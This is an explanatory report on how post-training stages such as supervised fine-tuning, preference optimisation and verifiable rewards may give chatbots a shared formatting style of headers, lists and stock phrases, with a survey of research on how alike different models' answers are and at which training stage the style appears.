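# Why Post-Training Gives Chatbots a Uniform, Heavily Structured Writing Style

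## What is the chatbot house style, and how are chatbots trained?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer written questions with written text. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict how a text continues. Although competing companies build these chatbots, their answers often share a layout of headers, bullet points, bold phrases, a summary line, and sentences that announce what comes next. The chatbot house style is this layout used by default, whether or not the question calls for it. A numbered list is good practice in a recipe, but its use in answering a question that three sentences would settle needs another explanation. Most of the proposed explanations concern post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

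### One answer in two forms

Suppose someone asks whether hot leftovers can go straight into the fridge. In house style, the answer might look like this:

> **Storing Hot Leftovers Safely**
>
> Here's what you need to know about cooling leftovers:
>
> - **Yes, you can:** A modern fridge copes well with a warm dish.
> - **Watch the clock:** Leftovers should go in within two hours of cooking, because bacteria multiply quickly in lukewarm food.
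> - **Split large batches:** A deep pot of soup stays warm in the middle for hours, so divide it among shallow containers first.
>
> **In short:** Refrigerate leftovers promptly, and divide large batches first.

The same advice also fits into two short paragraphs:

> Yes, a modern fridge can handle a warm dish. Leftovers should go in within two hours of cooking, because bacteria multiply quickly in lukewarm food.
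>
> A deep pot of soup stays warm in the middle for hours, so it's better to divide the soup among shallow containers first.

The longer version gives a cook no more information than the prose version. It opens with a header, followed by a signposting sentence, which announces the parts of the answer without adding content. Each item in the bullet list that follows starts with a bold label, and a summary line at the end repeats advice from the bullets.

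A language model outputs a string of characters, so it cannot produce large or bold type directly and instead marks formatting with a notation called markdown. Hash signs at the start of a line make a header, a hyphen makes a bullet, and a pair of asterisks on each side of a phrase makes it bold. Gruber (2004) announced markdown as a tool that let web writers work in readable plain text and then converted it into HTML, the code behind web pages. Plain-text email was the biggest influence on the notation, according to the project's home page, Daring Fireball's *Markdown*.

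Readers of a chatbot's website rarely see those marks. Chat sites use ready-made converters to display them as headings and bold type, according to *MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Without a converter, the hash signs and asterisks would appear on the screen. A model's default formatting can also depend on where it is used. In OpenAI's API, which lets developers' own software call its models, GPT-5 does not use markdown by default because some applications cannot display it, according to the company's prompting guide as quoted in the developer-forum post *FYI*.

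Chen and colleagues treat the formatting as a skill that a good chatbot should have, rather than a fault. For their benchmark, they asked nine models questions without specifying a format, had a strong model such as GPT-4o rewrite each answer in markdown, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the structure of the original matched the rewrite. They chose questions that they thought deserved a formatted answer, but plain prose still loses points under this measure however good its content is.

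### From text predictor to assistant

Training happens in stages, each of which gives the model a different kind of signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, describes these stages in detail.

Developers build a chatbot from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given a passage, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training signal is the token that actually came next, so it comes from the people who wrote the passage, most of them with no such use in mind, and the developers who selected it. Lambert says training usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that labs gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much data as they use. The resulting model continues text and does little else. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's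 Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning. Developers assemble prompts paired with finished answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. The task is still next-token prediction, but Lambert's *Lecture 2* explains that developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss calculation, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. It learns to predict the formatting in the answers, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text, in the same way it learns to predict the words.

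It matters, then, who writes the examples. People wrote most of them for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, and Lambert puts the number at roughly 10,000. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Machine-written examples have since become the dominant source for this stage, so new chatbots learn to answer largely from the output of older ones.

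Imitation requires a person or model to write a good answer. Picking the better of two answers is much easier, so developers also use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which was preferred. Professional annotators supply much of it. They typically mark their choice on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers then usually reduce to a win or loss. Users contribute when they choose between two answers shown side by side on a chat site, or when they click a thumb up or down. An AI judge, a language model instructed to compare or grade answers, can do the same work for less money. For some prompts, a short program can build the pairs, for instance by checking which of two poems starts every sentence with the letter g.

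Lambert points out that the winning answer only has to be preferred to the other one, and sometimes both are wrong. The label also doesn't record why the annotator chose it. An annotator who picked the bulleted answer about leftovers might have liked the bullets, the summary line, or just the impression of thoroughness, and the data would look the same in every case.

### Turning choices into scores

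A reward model extends those choices to answers that nobody has compared. Developers commonly build one by attaching a small extra layer to a language model, so that it outputs a single number for a whole answer. This number is the reward, r. To connect rewards with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise wins and losses into scores. It assigns each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Neural networks can also output negative numbers, so each strength is written as e to the power r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives

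P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model gives the house-style answer about leftovers a score of 2.0 and the prose answer 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose the house-style answer in about 73 comparisons out of 100. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. To train the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the recorded pairs. With these scores, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator picked the house-style answer and 1.31 if they picked the prose. Training reduces the loss by moving the two scores towards the annotator's choice.

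The formula is a convenient simplification. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that people's preferences drift over time, depend on how the question is framed, and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent circular preferences. Each score also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, format and taste into a single number, so a developer cannot simply look up how much an answer's bullet points contributed to its score.

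Preference optimisation is the stage that changes the chatbot itself, by making preferred or high-scoring answers more likely. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update shifts the model towards the kinds of answer that scored well. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and the heavier developers make it, the less the model can change. The training signal comes directly from the reward model and only indirectly from the annotators. The score usually applies to the whole answer, so when a correct answer earns a high reward, its layout becomes more likely along with its facts.

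Simpler methods can achieve a similar result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reinforcement learning step. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model. In rejection sampling, developers also fine-tune the model on the selected answers. They commonly draw 10 to 30 answers or more per prompt.

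Lambert illustrates the effect this stage can have with two Tülu 3 answers to a request to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback. After SFT alone, the 70-billion-parameter model answered in four paragraphs of prose. After DPO, it gave much the same information in a longer answer with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists for applications and challenges, even though the developers had used a version of DPO that controls for length. This example covers only one prompt and one family of models, so it doesn't measure how much DPO changes style in general.

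Developers later added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, not a person, scores each answer. Teaching notes from Calvin University list the usual checks: computing the answer to a maths problem, running the test suite on a piece of code, and confirming that the model called the right tool. A correct solution earns the same reward whether it has 5 lines or 500, and if the program checks only correctness, headers and bold type don't affect the reward either.

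InstructGPT went through these stages roughly once and in this order, but few current chatbots do. Tülu 3 followed its million SFT examples with about a million preference pairs and then a small RLVR run on some 10,000 prompts. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developers began with over 100,000 examples of worked reasoning and ran RLVR until the gains levelled off. They then fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, mostly filtered from the model's own output, and finished with a mix of automatic checks and preference-based reward models. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then teach one final model to reproduce them all. Kimi K3 combines nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Because developers repeat stages and reuse model output, a formatting habit can enter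 a model at several points, and a later stage can pass on what an earlier one taught.

### Where the style could come from

This report considers seven causes, and more than one can operate at once. The earliest is formatted text in the pretraining data. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) argues that base models learn to produce structured text from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub, where programmers share code and documentation, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Developers who filter the web for clear, well-organised text would then unintentionally select for markdown. There is no public figure for how much of the training data is markdown, but if the argument holds, base models should produce headers and bullets before any post-training.

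Imitation in SFT is another possible cause of the style. If the example answers contain headers and bold labels, the model learns to produce them, and if the examples come from a few popular chatbots, models from different companies will learn the same style. If imitation is the cause, the style should appear right after SFT and vary with the examples.

Another possible cause is that people like the look of structured answers. Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to users who judge quickly, and the same could be true of formatted ones. Freeburg blames the choice of annotators, whom he describes as disproportionately technical people comfortable with structured writing, but offers no measurements of them. Showing people the same content in two layouts would test whether they prefer the structured one.

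A reward model could also reflect human taste inaccurately. Format bias is a preference for formatted answers beyond what their content or usefulness warrants, and a reward model or AI judge may have more of it than the people it stands in for. Lambert lists formatting habits among the known biases of preference data, though he thinks they are easier to detect and reduce than flattery. Optimisation could also cause excess formatting, even if the reward model matched human taste exactly. If training keeps pushing towards whichever layout scores slightly higher, the chatbot might format far more often than people would choose.

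Competition on rankings could add outside pressure to format heavily. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two models and vote, and the votes determine the rankings. AlpacaEval, another popular test, uses an AI judge. Models that format heavily may rank higher without giving better answers, so some rankings now adjust for style.

The last possible cause is deliberate product design, since companies may format answers because they think it helps. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to use bold, italics and bullet lists "judiciously to aid the user in scanning the response". OpenAI thus asks for restraint but also gives a reason to format. It revised the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to this rule among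 the main edits. It is hard to establish from outside how much such a rule shapes the answers because, as Lambert observes, hardly anyone can audit the path from the written rule through the annotators' labels to the finished model.

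## How alike are different chatbots' answers?

All seven explanations assume that chatbots' answers are alike. Answers can be alike in meaning or in form, and evidence for one kind of likeness is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two chatbot answers that readers found more alike in meaning than in form. Both were about linear graphs, which are chains of points joined in a row. One answer had headed sections on properties, applications and related concepts, with bold labels throughout and a conclusion. The other had only a short, incorrect definition, a list of four connections and a drawing of the chain. The pair scored 0.852 out of a maximum of 1 on a standard automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Three people who read both answers rated them on average 2 out of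 5 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

### Do chatbots say the same things?

The best-known evidence for uniformity concerns the content of chatbots' answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as one for a metaphor about time, and sent each request 50 times to more than 70 models. The Hechinger Report reported that answers from different companies' models were often indistinguishable. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

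Jiang and colleagues compared the answers using embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models, which come from the same company, wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

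Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such pairs mostly answer different questions, so any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher, regardless of which models wrote them. They took answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one that called time a river and another that called it a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they sorted answers by idea, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

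In the original study, 61.2% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So an excess remains, by a factor of about two to three, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggested. The figures for different models seem weaker still, since their lowest average, 0.71, is about what two different ideas score. *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline, which addresses part of the problem.

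The two groups also disagree about the paper's main example. Jiang and colleagues plotted the metaphors for time and saw two visual clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In the original answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used anything to do with weaving, with the rest spread across rarer images, so the description of two clusters was wrong. The answers were still heavily concentrated on one metaphor, and the river's share was 80.5% in a fresh set of 750 answers from 15 newer models.

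It is less clear whether this concentration is unique to machines. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither group of researchers knows how often a few hundred people would do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small crowdsourced pilot to find out, but discarded it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Some standard creativity tests do have human baselines. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models score as well as people or better, but their answers vary much less from model to model than people's do from person to person.

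Patel and colleagues also examined whether different providers' chatbots have become more alike over time. They gave 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of ordinary objects. They grouped the models into nine successive periods and measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers from different providers. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the open-ended requests. The trend was downward in all 1,000 resamplings of the models used to represent each provider, so its direction looks reliable for these prompts, although the decline on the open-ended requests is slight and each model answered each prompt only once.

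These results are little evidence about headers and bullet points, because embeddings of whole answers barely reflect style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers by the same model to different questions had an average similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for two answers by different models. If a shared layout raised the score much, the same-model figure should have been clearly higher. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers, and the embedding scores did not correlate significantly with the ratings for form. Researchers have to measure style directly to find out whether chatbots share one.

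### Lists, headers and stock phrases

Qiu and colleagues compared chatbots' answers using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and presentation. They began with 300 open-ended questions and removed any instructions about style or format, so that each model would use its default layout. After they discarded broken or irrelevant answers, 279 questions remained, each with at least 30 usable answers from each of 18 models.

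For every measure they calculated three distances. The within-model distance compares answers by one model to the same question. The between-model distance compares answers by different models to the same question. The random distance compares answers drawn from the whole pool, regardless of model or question, and serves as a rough upper limit. They combined the three into a normalised similarity score:

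N = (random − between) / (random − within)

An N of 1 means that answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model do, and an N of 0 means that they differ as much as answers picked at random.

Some of the measures are yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer contains a header. For these, the distance is the share of pairs in which only one answer has the feature.

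| Feature | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any list | 7.2% | 16.1% | 36.8% | 0.700 |
| Any bold or italics | 7.3% | 23.5% | 32.7% | 0.364 |
| Any header | 8.0% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 6.8% | 32.4% | 35.7% | 0.115 |
| Stock closing | 10.0% | 30.4% | 32.7% | 0.101 |

When one model answers the same question twice, only 8.0% of the time does one answer have a header and the other not. When two different models answer it, this happens 40.4% of the time, not far below the 50.7% for random pairs. The score for headers is therefore (50.7 − 40.4) / (50.7 − 8.0), or about 0.24. The same calculation for lists gives (36.8 − 16.1) / (36.8 − 7.2), or about 0.70.

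The raw percentages are more informative than N, which Qiu and colleagues treat only as a relative ranking. Different models mostly use lists for the same questions, which suggests that the question strongly influences whether an answer contains a list. Whether an answer has headers depends far more on the model. Headers are also common, since random pairs of answers can mismatch half the time only if roughly half of all answers have a header. So typically one chatbot uses headers in its answer to a question and another doesn't, and each usually does the same if asked again.

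Stock phrases vary the most between models. Qiu and colleagues counted an opening as stock if it commented on the question before answering it ("That's a great question", "Certainly!"), and a closing if it offered more help or signed off ("I hope this helps"). Two models answering the same question differ in their use of these phrases nearly as much as random pairs do, so whether a chatbot uses them depends on the chatbot and hardly at all on the question.

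Readers seem to notice lists first. In the study with human raters, list use had the strongest correlation with their judgments of form, at 0.590, compared with 0.389 for headers and almost zero for stock openings and closings. Chatbots may strike people as uniform partly because the feature readers weigh most is also the formatting feature on which the models differ least.

The content measures support the idea that models say similar things in different words. Whole-answer embeddings had the highest N of all 25 measures, at 0.905. A measure that matches the two answers sentence by sentence had an N of 0.805, while BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, had an N of only 0.341.

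#### Changes from 2024 to 2026

To see whether models are growing more alike, Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), one per family per year. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between models fell by 39.8% for list use and by 21.1% for list density (list items per 100 words). Models also converged in paragraphs per 100 words. The distance for headers rose by 8.0%, but the uncertainty interval includes zero, so there was no clear change. Differences grew by 31.5% in answer length, 85.1% in stock openings and 169.0% in stock closings.

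The fall in the distance for lists means that the models now match more often in their use of lists, which could happen whether they were all using more lists or all using fewer. The distance for stock closings may have risen because some makers trained the sign-offs away and others kept them, though Qiu and colleagues did not test that.

Each model's answers also became more like one another. The distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the measures and shrank on 17 of those, while the distance between answers from different models changed significantly on 21 and grew on 14. A user who stays with one chatbot may therefore see more repetition than before, even though different chatbots have become less alike in many respects.

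These results partly confirm the convergence that Patel and colleagues reported. The embedding distance between models also fell here, by 10.0%. But the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%, so the models seem to have converged on broad themes while diverging in the particular points they make. The sentence-level measure is probably the better one, because it correlated more strongly with human ratings of meaning (0.606, against 0.417 for embeddings). However, with only 90 pairs, the margins of error overlap.

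The study's main weakness is its choice of models. Collecting dozens of answers per question is expensive, so Qiu and colleagues used small open models and the lightest commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They warn that larger commercial systems may behave differently.

### Recognising the maker

Chatbots' answers differ enough that a trained classifier can usually tell which chatbot wrote one. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the flagship chatbots of late 2024. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

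They then removed one kind of information after another to see what the classifier relied on. In the most relevant test, they replaced all the text with a placeholder and kept only the markdown (headers, bullets, numbers, code blocks, and bold or italic marks). A classifier trained on this formatting alone still picked the right chatbot 73.1% of the time. For four smaller open models, the figure was 77.7%, compared with 25% by chance. For the base versions of those four, it was only 38.5%, probably because base models mostly write plain text.

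Counts of each markdown element show formatting differences that the classifier could use. Claude left many answers without any bold text or headers, while the other four chatbots used both more often. In Sun and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT puts a header over its title and bolds the key point of each numbered item, while Claude writes plain numbered lists and bullets. Both styles are recognisable as chatbot formatting, but a reader comparing them side by side could learn to tell them apart.

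Layout is only one of several clues to which chatbot wrote an answer. When Sun and colleagues told the four open models to answer in plain text without lists or bold type, a classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. For the five chatbots, accuracy was still 88.9% after the words of each answer were shuffled into random order, because each chatbot has characteristic words. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Even after another model had translated the answers into Chinese, a classifier got 91.8% right. Summarising each answer in one paragraph lowered accuracy much more, to 58.1%.

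A classifier trained on thousands of examples can exploit a tiny difference as long as it is consistent, so the chatbots' answers could still be very similar despite the 97.1% accuracy. To test this, Sun and colleagues left out each chatbot in turn, trained a classifier on answers from the others and Microsoft's Phi-4, and made it attribute the omitted chatbot's answers to one of those models. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, along with most of Claude's and Gemini's.

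Shared training examples may make chatbots' answers more alike. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' answers apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned one base model, Qwen, on answers from Llama and, separately, on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. Both experiments show that fine-tuning passes on the habits of the model that wrote the examples.

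The chatbots in that study are two years old, but newer ones remain just as recognisable. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and a third model, Argon, tell texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apart almost perfectly. The three also describe each maker's prose consistently. Claude treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit, ends quietly and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini uses many adjectives, intensifiers and clichés. GPT uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the Oxford comma. These descriptions cover wording, tone and punctuation, so they don't show how often each company's latest chatbot uses headers.

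The same study found traits of Claude in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and traits of GPT in texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's models. But it cautions that a detector may attribute an unfamiliar model's text to a known company only because it has no better answer. For most of the open-model texts that the detectors credited to Claude, they cited few of Claude's distinctive traits. Sun and colleagues' figure for Grok needs the same caution, since their classifier could not answer "none of these".

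Smaller studies also show differences in layout. In *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (2026), six models answered 25 requests for advice on careers, relationships and other personal matters. DeepSeek's models formatted the most, and its reasoning model put part of one answer in a code block, which is meant for programs. The amount of formatting can also change between releases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) finds that a release labelled "preview" uses more headers, lists and tables than one labelled "stable", which more often writes continuous prose.

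### Chatbot prose beside human prose

Whether the differences between chatbots' styles are large or small depends on how much people's styles differ. The most useful comparison comes from *QUDsim* (2025), which measures how similar two texts are in discourse structure, the way they move from one point to the next, even if their content has little in common. In obituaries for different people, models reused the same structure more than human authors did. Texts by two different models writing from different prompts were also closer in structure than obituaries by two human authors. Obituaries are among the more formulaic things that people write, which makes the result more striking, but it may not hold for everyday chatbot answers.

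Evidence on signposting is thinner and comes from essays rather than chat. Linguists call words that guide the reader through a text or show the writer's attitude to it metadiscourse. *Rhetorical distinctions* compares argumentative essays by ChatGPT and British university students. ChatGPT relied on transitions and on references to other parts of the text, such as "as noted above". It used significantly fewer hedges, emphatic words and expressions of attitude than the students, and its essays came across as more impersonal. This fits the impression that chatbots announce their structure more than they engage the reader in argument, but these counts cover a broader range of markers than full signposting sentences such as "Here's what you need to know".

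ChatGPT doesn't always add such markers when it revises a text. *AI and Metadiscourse* compares 240 texts by learners of English with GPT-4o's revisions of them. The revised versions had significantly fewer transitions and more expressions of attitude, the reverse of what one would expect from the essay comparison. Learners may already overuse transitions, and a model has less room to impose its own structure when it edits someone else's text. Chatbots seem to add these markers mainly when they write from scratch.

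*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) also distinguishes between writing and editing. In one experiment, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini each wrote 2,500 documents across five domains, and a classifier using simple statistics could distinguish both models' work from human writing. Variety of vocabulary was a strong signal for both models, but most of the other signals differed. The mix of vowels and consonants and the reading level were signals for GPT, while burstiness, a measure of how unevenly a text is written, was a signal for Gemini. AI prose thus has a few common traits and a larger set of habits specific to each model.

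Formatting follows a similar pattern, and chatbots' style is uniform only in that sense. Chatbots share a repertoire of lists, headers, bold phrases and stock remarks, and different models largely use lists for the same questions. How much they use the other elements varies by maker and even by release, but each model's own style is very consistent. An explanation of the house style has to account for both the shared repertoire and this consistency within each model.

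## At which stage of training does the style appear?

Chatbots could pick up their shared style at any stage, because developers train base models on much the same web text and often fine-tune them on other models' answers. To find the source, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. The makers of the leading commercial chatbots keep their checkpoints private, so most of the evidence comes from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Few of the studies count headers or bullet points. Most measure how similar a model's answers are in content, which can become less varied at one stage while format changes at another.

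### What base models do before post-training

If the habit comes from web text, base models should already have it. Freeburg points out that The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, draws on GitHub and Stack Exchange, where people write in markdown. He gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same ten essay topics and counted headings, bullet points, numbered lists and bold phrases. The base model produced 28 of these in 8,186 words, while the instruction-tuned model produced 5 in 9,241. So a model can format its text without chatbot training, but in this pair post-training cut the rate by more than four-fifths.

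With only ten essays per model, those numbers are weak evidence. One heavily formatted essay could account for most of the base model's 28 features. In Freeburg's main comparison of twelve chatbots, the same instruction-tuned Llama produced 1.91 features per 1,000 words, about three and a half times its rate in this test, where he ran a compressed copy on his own hardware. Base models also don't reliably follow instructions. When told to write an essay, a base model may continue the prompt with a list of other assignments, which would count as formatting.

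Freeburg's theory is that web text gives every model a latent tendency to structure its writing, which post-training then strengthens or weakens. The twelve chatbots he tested did vary widely. When he asked for an essay without mentioning format, GPT-4.1 produced 6.27 markdown features per 1,000 words, and GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B produced none. But almost any result would fit the theory. He concedes this for em dashes, the main subject of his study, since he can attribute heavy use to post-training amplifying the tendency and light use to post-training suppressing it. A stronger test would need models whose training text contained little markdown, and he knows of no suitable ones.

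Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, goes further and argues that post-training adds nothing to the style. The study tracks 24 features, including headers, lists, punctuation marks and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature, Mahapatra divided its frequency in a model's output by its frequency in a large sample of training text, so a ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as that text does. Four of the models came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version. Their average ratios were:

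| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, but none of the changes is statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that the style does not depend on post-training. This doesn't follow, because a test that could not rule out chance (p = 0.26) doesn't show that nothing changed.

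The test was also weak because a single feature can dominate the average. The instruction-tuned OLMo used headers about 2,100 times as often as the comparison text. If the average weights all 24 features equally, headers account for more than four-fifths of OLMo's average of 104.60. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, "delve into" accounts for about 60% of the average, so the 14% fall after post-training is very weak evidence about layout.

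Mahapatra's explanation of why base models use formatting at all is more useful than the significance test. Training text includes novels, news and forum chatter, but people mostly prompt models for explanations, and explanatory documents contain more headers and lists than other writing. Structure also tends to continue once it has begun, since the first item in a list is most likely to be followed by a second. Together, these effects would make a model format more than its training text does on average, even without any reward for formatting, but they don't explain why the instruction-tuned OLMo put a header in nearly every output.

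### What supervised fine-tuning adds

The most direct evidence on format comes from Qiu and colleagues, who compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each of three training stages: SFT, DPO and RLVR. They used 263 open-ended questions and collected at least 30 usable answers to each question from each checkpoint. They also tested the base models, but had to show them three sample answers first. Because a base model may copy the layout of its samples, they ran each one twice, with and without markdown in the samples, and treated the results only as a reference. Even with the samples, 9% to 24% of the base models' answers were irrelevant, unfinished or otherwise unusable.

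Many of the differences in layout and stock phrases between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 became pronounced at SFT. After SFT, the two models grew more alike in the number of list items per 100 words, but by the end of RLVR they differed more often in whether they included a header and whether they opened or closed with a stock phrase. Differences in vocabulary richness grew during DPO and then shrank during RLVR.

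The content of the two models' answers converged throughout, with the embedding distance between them falling from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. DPO thus made their content more similar, even though their use of headers ended up less similar. Current chatbots show the same difference, as they largely use lists in the same situations but not headers. The comparison covers only two models, though, and a growing mismatch in headers doesn't mean that both used more of them, since the mismatch would be greatest if one model always used headers and the other never did.

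Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured content alone. They sent the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to two sizes of each model family, collected 50 answers to each request, and calculated how similar each model's answers to the same request were:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
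| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Almost the same requests drew the most uniform answers after SFT as after DPO and RLVR. Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers have converged by the end of SFT, before any training on preferences.

The OLMo figures support them, since later stages added at most 0.041. The case is weaker for Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically score 0.70 or 0.72 even when they express different ideas. If the two studies' scores are comparable, the smaller Tülu model's answers after SFT were no more alike than expected for answers to the same request, and most of the excess similarity appeared with DPO.

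#### Can fine-tuning create a habit?

Fortier and colleagues also asked whether SFT creates sameness or exposes a preference that the base model already had. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images under study. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. It still clearly favoured one image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time, so the preference must have come from somewhere other than the added metaphors.

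Next, Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data. In one version of the experiment, before the addition, 57% of the model's metaphors for time compared it to a river. Adding another river metaphor raised that share to 90%. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich lowered it to 39%, but the model never used the sandwich metaphor. When the researchers instead added each topic's sixth most common image, that image made up at most 12% of the topic's metaphors. They conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but cannot introduce one.

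The paper's own results limit that conclusion, because the model did start to use the sandwich example when it was repeated five to seven times. A production dataset for SFT may hold a million examples or more, and if many of them have bold labels, that pattern appears far more than seven times. So a base model's resistance to one odd image is no reason to think it would resist a layout.

The experiment suggests that form spreads more easily than content. About 3% of the training examples were enough to teach the model to write metaphors as "X is a Y". When the researchers changed the pattern to "Like Y, X is", the model learned that too, and the images it used most often stayed much the same. They did not test headers or lists, but putting a bold label on each bullet is also a pattern that can apply to any topic.

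A base model can also show some of a chatbot's sameness without further training. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete metaphors. With a plain introduction, the images varied widely. Llama's images for time, for example, ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's answer might, 87% of Llama's metaphors for time compared it to a river. OLMo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of its metaphors, and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

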